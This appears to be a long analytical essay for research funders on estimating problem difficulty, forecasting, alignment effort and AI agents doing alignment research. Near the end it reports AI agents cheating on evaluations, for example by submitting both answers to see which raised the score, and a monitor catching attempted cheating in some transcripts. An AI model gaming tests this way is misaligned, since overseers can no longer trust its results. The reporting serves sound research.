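Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light was a wave in a medium called the luminiferous ether, much as sound is a wave in air. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so on this theory it should be moving through the ether, and light should take slightly longer to go back and forth along the direction of motion than the same distance across it.

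In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the difference. They sent two beams of light along perpendicular paths about 11 metres long, then recombined them to make a pattern of light and dark bands. Turning the apparatus through 90 degrees should have shifted the pattern by about 0.4 of the distance between bands. The shift they saw was less than a twentieth of that.

A better instrument would not have revealed the Earth's speed through the ether. In 1905 Albert Einstein's special relativity took the speed of light to be the same for every observer, which made the ether unnecessary, and physicists gradually stopped asking how fast the Earth moves through it. Nobody had proved that the ether didn't exist, so a funder in 1890 could only have become more doubtful as careful measurements kept finding nothing. The work was still valuable because it provided evidence for relativity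 and because the LIGO observatory used the same kind of instrument, with four-kilometre arms, to detect gravitational waves in 2015.

### How often this happens

Hilbert's list is the best-known source for estimating how often problems prove impossible, false or badly posed. The Simons Foundation gave the status of each problem in June 2026, and the table groups the resolved ones by answer.

| Status in June 2026 | Number of Hilbert's problems |
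|---|---|
| Resolved, with a positive answer | 3 |
| Resolved, with a negative answer | 4 |
| Resolved for some cases | 5 |
| Complicated | 7 |
| Unresolved | 3 |
| Too vague | 1 |

Four of the seven resolved problems therefore had negative answers, but the share depends on how one classifies the rest. Many mathematicians also count the 11th and 19th problems as resolved, which would make the share four of nine. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November settled only part of the eighth problem, which also includes the Goldbach conjecture.

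A problem can change category even after it seems resolved. Mathematicians thought Josip Plemelj had given a positive solution to Hilbert's 21st problem in 1908, but Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1990. Other Hilbert problems were badly posed. The fourth is too vague to have a clear answer, and mistakes in the wording of the 12th probably delayed progress on it.

In the larger sample from OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among 372 results, or 21%. This understates the share of results that disprove a statement, because some of the others do so by a general argument. The 78 are about 2% of the roughly 4,000 problems the model tried, and nobody knows how many of the unsolved ones are false.

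Epoch AI combined very rough guesses about each problem in its *FrontierMath: Open Problems* to judge how many have no solution that its programs could accept. It estimated that the share is very likely at least 10% and probably below 40%. The programs can check an object that someone finds, but they can't check a proof that no such object exists. Some objects may exist but be too large to check. Epoch AI left out problems that mathematicians agree have no solution, which lowers the share.

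The trial on 68 Erdős conjectures mostly avoids this difficulty because a disproof counts as a success. For example, one problem is to find how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom listed a separate conjecture for each number. At least two of the three must be false, so a model could not succeed on those if only proofs counted. Adamczewski and Bloom also name three ambiguous problems that contained several possible questions, and say they chose the one closest to the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest.

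| List | Rate | What the list selects for |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems | 4 of 7 resolved problems had a negative answer | Broad questions that one mathematician thought fruitful |
| OpenAI's October results | 78 of 372 were counterexamples | Problems that a model could settle |
| *FrontierMath: Open Problems* | 10% to 40% may have no acceptable solution | Problems with answers that a program can check |
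| Erdős conjectures | At least 3 of 65 problems were ambiguous | Hard problems that interested Erdős and Bloom |

Epoch AI's range is the most useful starting point for a funder who wants a particular object or method that may not exist. If either a yes or a no would settle the question, q should be much lower. If difficulty is log-uniform over six orders of magnitude, the first doubling of effort has a 4.5% chance of success when q is 10% and a 3% chance when q is 40%. Choosing the wrong q within that range matters much less than a tenfold error in estimating the effort so far. Epoch AI's range already reflects people's failures to solve these problems, so updating it on those failures would count them twice.

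### Tasks that only seemed impossible

People can also be too quick to conclude that something is impossible. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades of tiny improvements, many computer scientists adopted the hypothesis that no method could lower either exponent.

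The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were both false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in Lean, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended the algorithm.

The evidence for the hypotheses had seemed good. Researchers had proved that 3SUM needs about n² steps if an algorithm may only make certain comparisons of three numbers at a time. But others had shown that comparisons of six numbers reduce the number of comparisons needed to about n times the square of log n, which suggested that the three-number limit was too restrictive. The new algorithm avoids both limits by turning the problem into one about counting triangles in a network, then using matrix multiplication.

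Researchers had also linked 3SUM and shortest paths to many other problems that nobody could solve faster. These links made the hypotheses look better supported, but the failures were not independent. A faster method for one problem often gives a faster method for others, so decades of failure on 20 linked problems may be largely the same failure counted 20 times. When the new algorithm arrived, the same links led to faster algorithms for many of these problems at once.

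The necessary tools had existed for more than 40 years. The algorithm modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with different identities and failed. In another paper, Kuszmaul, Mathialagan and Vassilevska Williams had called the 3SUM hypothesis a "long-standing barrier" and studied an easier version of the problem, in which a computer can prepare the data before the questions arrive. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different solution to 3SUM in about five pages.

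The improvement is far too small to matter in practice. Even ignoring the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would halve the work only once the list reached about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The result shows that an exponent below 2 is possible, but a useful speed-up could still be impossible.

Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, argues that such hypotheses are useful even if they turn out to be false, because researchers can use them to decide where not to look. Many geometric problems had seemed hard only because a faster method for them would have refuted the 3SUM hypothesis. Fischer shows that 19 of them are still hard if a different hypothesis, about finding evenly spaced numbers in a set, is true. Using hypotheses this way is sensible for someone choosing what to work on this year, but it also discourages attempts, so the lack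 of a solution becomes weaker evidence that none exists. Until someone proves that a task is impossible, q should stay below 100%.

### Leaving room for "never"

A prior can allow for impossible problems by putting some probability on "never" and spreading the rest over finite difficulties. Laplace's rule of succession puts no probability on "never". After n failures, it gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, which shrinks so slowly that success is certain if people keep trying forever.

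The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published an alternative in 1932. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain it as a way to become confident in a general law, such as the Goldbach conjecture, after seeing many cases that fit and none that don't. For a series of failed attempts, the law is that every attempt fails. Haldane's rule starts with even odds on that law and uses Laplace's rule if it is false. After n failures, the probability of "never" is

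(n + 1) / (n + 2),

and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2)². Suppose ten attempts have failed. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the next 11 will all fail too, while Haldane's gives 96%.

Haldane's rule becomes pessimistic very quickly because it gives the first attempt an even chance of success if success is possible at all. Wagenmakers and colleagues also give a version with a lower initial chance, which the last column of the table sets at 1 in 101.

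| Failed attempts | Next attempt succeeds, Laplace | Next attempt succeeds, Haldane | "Never", Haldane | "Never", if a first success was less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.7% | 92% | 52% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 92% |

The last column is more reasonable for research problems, since nobody expects to solve a famous conjecture on the first attempt. The Jacobian conjecture shows how the basic rule can fail. If each of the 87 years without a counterexample counts as a failed attempt to find one, Haldane's rule gives a 99% chance that nobody would ever find one, and about a 1 in 7,900 chance that someone would in the next year. One failure chosen in hindsight doesn't refute the rule, but years are a poor measure of attempts, especially when a new kind of searcher arrives.

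Failure raises q, the probability that a problem will never be solved, more slowly under the log-uniform prior with a lump at "never" than under Haldane's rule, because the prior allows for solvable problems that are extremely hard. If q starts at 50% and difficulty ranges over six orders of magnitude, failure over the first three raises q to only 67%. Haldane's rule gives 67% after a single failed attempt.

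### When a substitute will do

Sometimes people get what they wanted from a problem without solving it. Engineers can solve fifth-degree equations approximately, and a drug now does much of what people wanted from an HIV vaccine. A funder who counts only solutions to the original problem will undervalue research that may lead to a substitute. Suppose a programme has a 30% chance of solving its problem and a 40% chance that the problem is impossible. If a quarter of impossible problems still lead to a substitute worth half as much as a solution, counting substitutes raises the programme's expected value from 30% to 35% of the value of a solution.

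It is hard to judge whether the substitute is good enough. Many of the Erdős problems that AI appeared to solve became easy only because the AI had misread them. A funder can guard against this by deciding in advance what the solution is for, then checking whether the substitute serves that purpose.

Some people argue that the general problem of alignment is impossible to solve. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that extends Turing's. The theorem shows that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. It follows that no procedure can tell, for every possible AI system, whether it is aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a similar case but accepts that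 narrower problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

Developers could build only systems whose safety they can verify, rather than trying to check every possible program. Mathematicians similarly solve many kinds of equation even though no method works for all of them. Rice's theorem doesn't show whether verifiable systems would be capable enough to be useful, or how much work they would take to build.

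## Surveys and forecasts: how well experts judge difficulty

Suppose a problem's difficulty could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and an expert estimates 10,000. If such estimates are always within a factor of ten of the truth, the range shrinks to between 1,000 and 100,000, and the chance that 500 researcher-years will be enough falls from 45% to zero. That would be very useful to a funder, but only if experts are that accurate.

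Experts usually forecast when a problem will be solved and rarely estimate its difficulty in researcher-years. The date depends on both how hard the problem is and how much work people will do on it, so a forecast could be wrong because the expert misjudged either one.

### Dates for the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, years before the date predicted on the forecasting site Metaculus. A year earlier, the site's median date was December 2059, according to Metaculus' *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, which lists 21 forecasters for a question on the remaining Millennium problems. The forecast was still in the 2040s in July, and it was 2035 just before the announcement, as shown in a chart from the site that Mowshowitz reproduces.

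Traders on two play-money markets expected a proof sooner. In February 2026, 16 traders gave a 75% chance of no proof by 2028, according to Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*. They gave 20% to a collaboration between people and AI, which is how the proof came about, and 3% to AI alone. In June, 85 forecasters on the site Manifold gave a 42% chance that an AI program would resolve the hypothesis before 2035, according to the aggregator Coinrithm.

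The last column of the table converts each forecast into a yearly chance, assuming a constant hazard.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Metaculus | Median of December 2059 | 2% |
| February 2026, play-money market | 25% by 2028 | about 10% |
| June 2026, Manifold | 42% before 2035, by AI | 6% |
| July 2026, Metaculus | 2040s | 3% to 5% |
| November 2026, Metaculus | 2035 | 8% |

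The forecasters all gave low chances to something that was about to happen, but a prior based on ignorance would have done worse. The dated lists of conjectures imply a chance of 0.6% to 1% a year. The box model gives 0.6% if cumulative human effort grows by 4% a year and the highest plausible difficulty is a thousand times the effort so far. The forecasters therefore knew something that the base rate leaves out. We can't tell from a single proof which of their figures was right, though it is evidence for the higher ones.

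The experts may have misjudged how fast effort would grow more than how hard the problem was. Suppose the effective effort of AI systems rises tenfold in a year, and the problem's difficulty for them is log-uniform over six remaining orders of magnitude. The chance of a proof that year is then one in six. Estimating that chance well requires knowledge of AI as well as number theory.

There had been a recent warning. In October, AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis. Aaronson recalls being asked at dinner, the night before the announcement, whether a full proof was still several years away, and replying that nobody should be sure of that any more. Even so, the proof came as a huge surprise, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

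AI forecasts could be wrong too. Mowshowitz quotes an answer in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A constant hazard rate with Metaculus's median of 2035 would give about 0.9%. Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

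Forecasters did better on whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. In late 2024, the 63 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* gave a 92% chance that it would turn out to be true if it was proved or disproved by 2100. Mathematicians had a great deal of numerical evidence for the hypothesis, but that evidence was little help in predicting how long a proof would take.

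The proof also changed expectations for other problems. Within a week, traders on a real-money market raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. If the two problems' difficulties were independent and the searchers' abilities known, solving one would not change the odds of solving the other. The traders presumably concluded that AI was much more capable than they had thought. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction but thought 5% had been too low.

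### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress with a year and a half of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as the advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

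Todd had also taken part in a forecasting panel, and included those forecasts in the comparison.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
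| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The first four forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three or less, or by several months. In the last, a survey from December 2024, the researchers expected a wait of about 29 years, but the actual wait was about 21 months, shorter by a factor of 17. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

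This difference makes sense because test scores and revenue rise gradually, so forecasters can extend a trend, but an open problem has no score that shows how close anyone is. Todd attributes some of the errors to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Another mistake was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%, when on a logarithmic scale it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%.

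The comparison covers one short period of unusually fast progress, and most of its forecasts depended on the same trend. Someone who misjudged that trend would get many of them wrong, so the errors are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. People who expected a much faster trend overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had reached only about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development. By July 2026 their preliminary figure was 75%. Forecasters also expected little effect on employment and national output by now, which Todd counts as correct.

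### Ranking problems by difficulty

Experts' forecasts could still be useful to a funder if they got the dates wrong but the order in which problems are solved right. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides one test. The survey, run in autumn 2023, asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, and collected about 250 estimates per task. The researchers expected AI to need 12 years to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper, 17 to install the wiring in a new house, and 22 to prove theorems worth publishing in a top mathematics journal. They put solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium problem, last at 27 years, but it took three.

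The order was reasonable for people, since few mathematicians who can publish in a top journal could solve a Millennium problem. It failed for AI because a computer can check answers in mathematics, while wiring a house requires a capable robot. An expert who ranks problems by how hard people find them may therefore rank them badly for AI.

The AI Impacts forecasts also didn't improve as the solution approached. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected a solution around 2050, and those surveyed in 2024 expected one around 2054, although the two surveys may have combined answers differently. In mid-2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when an AI working independently would settle a Millennium problem and have the result published was July 2036. By June 2026 it had moved only to December 2035, according to Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*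 (2024). That question had only 17 forecasters, and waiting for a journal to publish the proof would add time however hard the problem was.

Ratings of individual problems could provide a more direct test. The mathematicians' guesses of how long Epoch AI's open problems would take span roughly two orders of magnitude, while the recorded costs of AI solutions span five. The costs are for a different set of problems, so the comparison can't show that the mathematicians' range was too narrow. The cash prizes Erdős offered for some of his problems are another kind of rating. As with the dated lists, a fair comparison of either kind of rating with the cost of solutions has to include the problems that are still open.

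A difficulty rating can also affect how much people work on a problem. For example, the Riemann hypothesis's reputation helped keep mathematicians away from it. If experts call a problem hopeless and others then avoid it, the problem stays open longer and the experts appear to have been right.

### What AI researchers say about alignment

Grace and colleagues also asked about alignment. They summarised the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, then asked how hard this problem is compared with other problems in AI. Of the respondents, 36% answered "harder" and 21% "much harder". More than half called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think that working on it was more valuable than working on other AI problems.

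The survey had 2,778 respondents, 15% of the researchers contacted, and most questions went to only some of the respondents. All had published at leading AI venues, but most may not have been alignment specialists. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newer survey, from 2024.

"Harder" could mean twice as much work or a thousand times as much. Suppose the difficulty of AI problems is log-uniform between 1 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and we learn for certain that alignment is harder than one of them chosen at random. The median for alignment rises from 1,000 to about 17,000 researcher-years. The central 80% of the probability shifts from between 4 and 250,000 researcher-years to between about 80 and 490,000, which is still a range of nearly four orders of magnitude.

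The wording of a question can also change the answers. Some respondents gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and others gave the chance for particular years. The first group's median forecast was 17 years away and the second's was 34. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast was 2116 instead of 2047. Grace and colleagues cite a study of college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they had seen examples of very unlikely events. Nobody has shown that questions about alignment's difficulty are this sensitive, but a funder should be wary of precise answers to them.

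### From the steam engine to the impossible

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a sketch on Twitter that placed the possible difficulty of alignment on a scale from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP as increasingly difficult points in between. Curves above the scale showed how different groups might distribute their probability across it. The sketch illustrated a range of views and was not based on a survey or measurements, but people who work on alignment have often used it to state their own beliefs.

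Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that researchers have seen little evidence to rule out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme. He was somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, but thought it could come close. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares problems by person-years and places alignment above the steam engine and probably below Apollo. It guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that the general alignment problem has no solution.

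The guess that 10% to 20% of the required effort has been spent is much more precise than it may seem. It puts the total difficulty between five and ten times the effort so far, so doubling the effort would certainly fail and increasing it tenfold would certainly succeed. A log-uniform prior with a maximum difficulty of a thousand times the effort so far gives a 10% chance of success for the doubling and 33% for the tenfold increase.

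The landmarks on the scale are also imprecise. Historians can estimate the labour behind the Apollo programme, but nobody knows how hard P versus NP is. If AI settles it in 2027, "as hard as P versus NP" will mean something quite different from what it did in 2023. People may also disagree about whether the scale measures total effort or the kind of safety problem engineers would face.

Low difficulty doesn't guarantee success either. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that people could still fail at a problem of that difficulty if governments and developers don't take the risk of extinction seriously. In the threshold model, a small D helps only if somebody does the work in time.

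### One broad prior or several narrow ones

When experts disagree this much, averaging their estimates can produce an answer that none of them believes. If half say 100 researcher-years and half say 1,000,000, the geometric mean is 10,000. A mixture keeps both possibilities by taking a weighted sum of the experts' distributions. Grace and colleagues combined their respondents' forecasts of dates this way, weighting each respondent equally.

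A mixture also lets us give more weight to the experts whose forecasts did better, which a single broad prior does not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should raise the first group's weight from 50% to 73% after the Navier–Stokes proof.

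The two approaches can also lead to different advice after failure. Suppose three groups of experts estimate a problem's difficulty at 100 to 1,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and 1 million to 10 million researcher-years. The groups are weighted equally, and each has a log-uniform prior within its range. The table compares their mixture with one log-uniform prior from 100 to 10 million.

| Researcher-years already failed | Next doubling succeeds, one broad prior | Next doubling succeeds, mixture |
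|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 15% |
| 100,000 | 15% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 30% | 30% |

A funder who believed the mixture would have no reason to go from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years unless the work could continue past 10,000. But the mixture's zero probabilities depend on every group being exactly right about the limits of its range, and past forecasts give little reason to expect that.

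If each group could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, its range widens to run from a tenth of its old minimum to ten times its old maximum. The three ranges then overlap, and the mixture covers 10 researcher-years to 100 million. Each factor of ten holds either 11% or 22% of the probability, so the mixture easily passes Cotton-Barratt's 30% test and isn't far from log-uniform. The misses on the Millennium problem, by factors of 9 and 17, suggest that this much widening is reasonable, although those errors were measured in years and included mistakes about how fast AI would improve.

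The weights are harder to justify, because a thousand researchers who have read the same papers don't provide a thousand independent estimates. A popular view may therefore deserve less weight than its share of the answers. Some experts also disagree about the question itself. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one survey respondent wrote that the current approach doesn't lead to general AI at all, and another was more worried about corporations using AI unethically. These views affect how much the respondents think alignment matters, but they aren't estimates of how many researcher-years it would take.

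## What this implies for more alignment research

Experts' estimates of how hard alignment is vary too widely to settle the question. A funder can still estimate the effort so far and use the box model to work out what more research might achieve under different assumptions.

### Counting the effort so far

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists AI safety organisations and estimates their full-time staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published research. It counts about 600 people in technical research in 2025 and another 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The technical staff had grown by 21% a year. If that rate had always held, their total effort would be about 3,000 researcher-years.

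Readers suggested corrections in both directions. One noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for earlier years upwards since a 2022 version, and inferred that the newest count might also need to rise by 50% to 100%, which would raise the total to between 4,500 and 6,000. Another remembered at most 30 people in the field in 2015, when McAleese's model had about 50. Growing from 30 to 600 people in ten years takes about 35% a year, which would lower the total to about 2,000.

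*How hard a problem is alignment*, from March 2026, uses a broader definition that includes academics and people who spend more than a quarter of their time on safety. Its author asked Claude and ChatGPT for several estimates and took the lowest minimum and the highest maximum, which gave a range of 3,600 to 27,000 researcher-years with a geometric mean of about 10,000. The estimates differed mainly in how far they scaled up McAleese's figures, so 10,000 is a convenient round number rather than a measurement.

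Spending has recently grown faster than the number of researchers. Philanthropic funders gave very roughly $550 million for AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals include policy work, count some money twice and leave out what AI companies spend on their own teams. Funding for alignment alone is much smaller. The AI Security Institute says total support for its Alignment Project, an international grant programme that began in July 2025, is £27 million. If a researcher-year costs £150,000, that pays for 180 researcher-years, about 2% of 10,000.

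### What the next doubling might achieve

Suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is solvable within y total researcher-years and that, if it is, its difficulty is log-uniform between z, the researcher-years spent so far, and y. The chance that the next doubling of effort solves it is then 0.7 × ln 2/ln(y/z).

| Highest difficulty as a multiple of effort so far | Next doubling | Tenfold increase | Next researcher-year, if z is 10,000 |
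|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.0% | 23% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.3% | 18% | 1 in 132,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5% | 12% | 1 in 197,000 |

As usual in the box model, uncertainty about the limit matters less than uncertainty about past effort. With a limit of 10,000 times the effort so far, the next researcher-year has a 1 in 47,000 chance of success if past effort (z) is 3,600 researcher-years, and a 1 in 355,000 chance if it is 27,000.

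Historical projects give some idea of which limits are plausible. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and that rocketry took 3.3 to 3.7 million from its first theory to the end of the Apollo programme. If z is 10,000, the rocketry effort was about 350 times as large as the whole alignment effort so far, and a limit of 1,000 times is about three times the rocketry effort. A limit of a million times is ten billion researcher-years, more than everyone alive could do in a year, so it makes sense only if AI systems do most of the work.

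At McAleese's growth rate, effort doubles about every 3.6 years. With the middle limit, that is a chance of about 1.5% a year.

### If the solution has to come before advanced AI

Cotton-Barratt's formulas value a solution by how much sooner it arrives. For alignment, a solution may be useful only if it comes before AI systems powerful enough to make a failure catastrophic. Let Z be the total effort people and AI systems will have made by then. The chance of success in time is

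p ln(Z/z) / ln(y/z).

If nobody else changes their plans, an extra researcher-year today raises Z by one, which adds

p / (Z ln(y/z)).

The divisor is Z instead of z because the extra year is decisive only if the problem is slightly too hard for everyone else's combined effort to solve by the deadline. The table assumes a 70% chance that the problem can be solved within 10,000 times the effort so far, and sets z to 10,000 researcher-years.

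| Total effort by the deadline, as a multiple of effort so far | Chance of a solution in time | Chance that one extra researcher-year is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 10 | 18% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 100 | 35% | 1 in 13 million |
| 1,000 | 53% | 1 in 130 million |

The first row is roughly what five years of growth at 20% a year would give. A hundredfold increase would probably need AI labour. It would make success five times as likely, but an extra researcher-year of ordinary work would be one fortieth as valuable. Someone who expects vast amounts of AI labour before the deadline should therefore be more hopeful about alignment, but expect less direct benefit from hiring one more person now.

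Nobody knows Z, however, and the average chance that an extra researcher-year is decisive depends mostly on the scenarios where Z is small. If Z is equally likely to be 2.5, 10 or 100 times the effort so far, that chance averages about 1 in 770,000, and 78% of it comes from the 2.5 case. Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, credits Cotton-Barratt with this argument. If advanced AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on its risks, so each of them matters more, which is a reason to do direct research now as a hedge.

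Ord mainly argued the other way, that early research may address the wrong risk or the wrong kind of system because people see distant problems poorly. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work that improved the field's direction or helped it grow might be worth ten times as much. At the time, surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI.

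The deadline formula shows why steering keeps its value when later effort is large. Suppose 100 researcher-years of early work make all later work 1% more effective. If later effort is about a million researcher-years, the improvement is equivalent to adding about 10,000 researcher-years, a hundred times what the same people would have contributed directly. A 1% improvement adds about 0.08 percentage points to the chance of success, however large the later effort is. It is hard to know which early work will have this effect, since people can claim it for almost any project.

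Researchers' distance from advanced AI has also become less of a problem since 2014. A later interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, describes the worry that researchers might spend years making neural networks safe, only for advanced AI to use a different design. Researchers can now study language models directly, and these are closely related to the systems that companies expect to build next. Direct work today is therefore less likely to be wasted, though a change of design could still make some of it irrelevant.

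### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems already do some alignment research with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. A score of 0 means the larger model does no better than the small one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

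Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a production-sized model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected they had not drawn out the larger model's judgements well enough.

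In August 2026, Anthropic described a broader experiment in which Claude tried to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of other models, including deception and flattery. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score. On deception, its methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours Claude because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas.

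Anthropic also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had used just over 2,000 training examples to close 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The experiment did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know.

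At the first experiment's price of about $22 an hour, $1 billion would buy roughly 23,000 researcher-years of agent time. If agent and human time were equivalent, this would raise the total from the 10,000 researcher-years humans have spent so far to 33,000, and the box model would give a 9% chance of success. However, the price comes from experiments on small models, where each training run took less than two hours. The agents also had a score to improve, which most alignment research lacks.

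Hours of agent time also overstate how many different ideas the agents explore. If agents share most of their ideas, a thousand of them may explore little more than ten would. When Wen and colleagues let their agents choose their own directions, the agents soon converged on a few, such as having a model learn from its own predictions. Giving each agent a different starting direction worked better. In Anthropic's experiment, 98% of the methods proposed for flattery used the same published technique.

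### What more labour cannot speed up

If people have to do a fifth of alignment research themselves, even instant and free AI work on the rest can raise output at most fivefold. If the prior's upper limit is 10,000 times the effort so far, a fivefold rise in total effort gives a 12% chance of success, compared with 35% for the hundredfold rise.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks the human share will be much smaller. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he wrote that decisions requiring research taste take up a very small fraction of the team's time, and that Claude already writes almost all of its research code. If the human share is 2%, output can rise fiftyfold, which gives a 30% chance. An informal poll in late 2025 suggests the team was still far from a fiftyfold increase. Alignment managers would have given up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools,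 which implies that the tools raised output by about 11% to 33%.

Some steps also have to happen in order. If a research programme needs 12 experiments that each take two months and depend on the one before, it takes two years whether ten agents are working on it or ten million. Ord gave this as a reason to start early but was unsure how early, because the business examples Ord knew of involved delays of at most a couple of years. Experiments on the largest models also need computing power that developers could use for other things.

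*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the main obstacles are institutional. It criticises the expectation that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to 12 months, once AI systems are capable enough to do it. On this view, more capable agents won't help much unless organisations have already built the capacity to direct and use their work. If so, a funder should pay for that capacity before the agents arrive.

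Checking may be the hardest step to speed up. Wen and colleagues spent far less time verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent inventing them, but the agents found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to submit both possible answers to a test question and see which raised the score. In the August experiment, a monitoring model found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most cases, because the written reasoning in the transcripts usually revealed them, but warned that this might not remain true. Wen and colleagues concluded that people's main work is now to design tests that agents can't easily exploit.

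### Whether alignment has a threshold

The calculations so far assume that alignment is one problem with one fixed difficulty. A reader of Kwa's essay on tractability suggested that alignment may be several problems, and that nobody has yet stated it precisely. If it is several problems, the chance of success depends on how they relate to each other.

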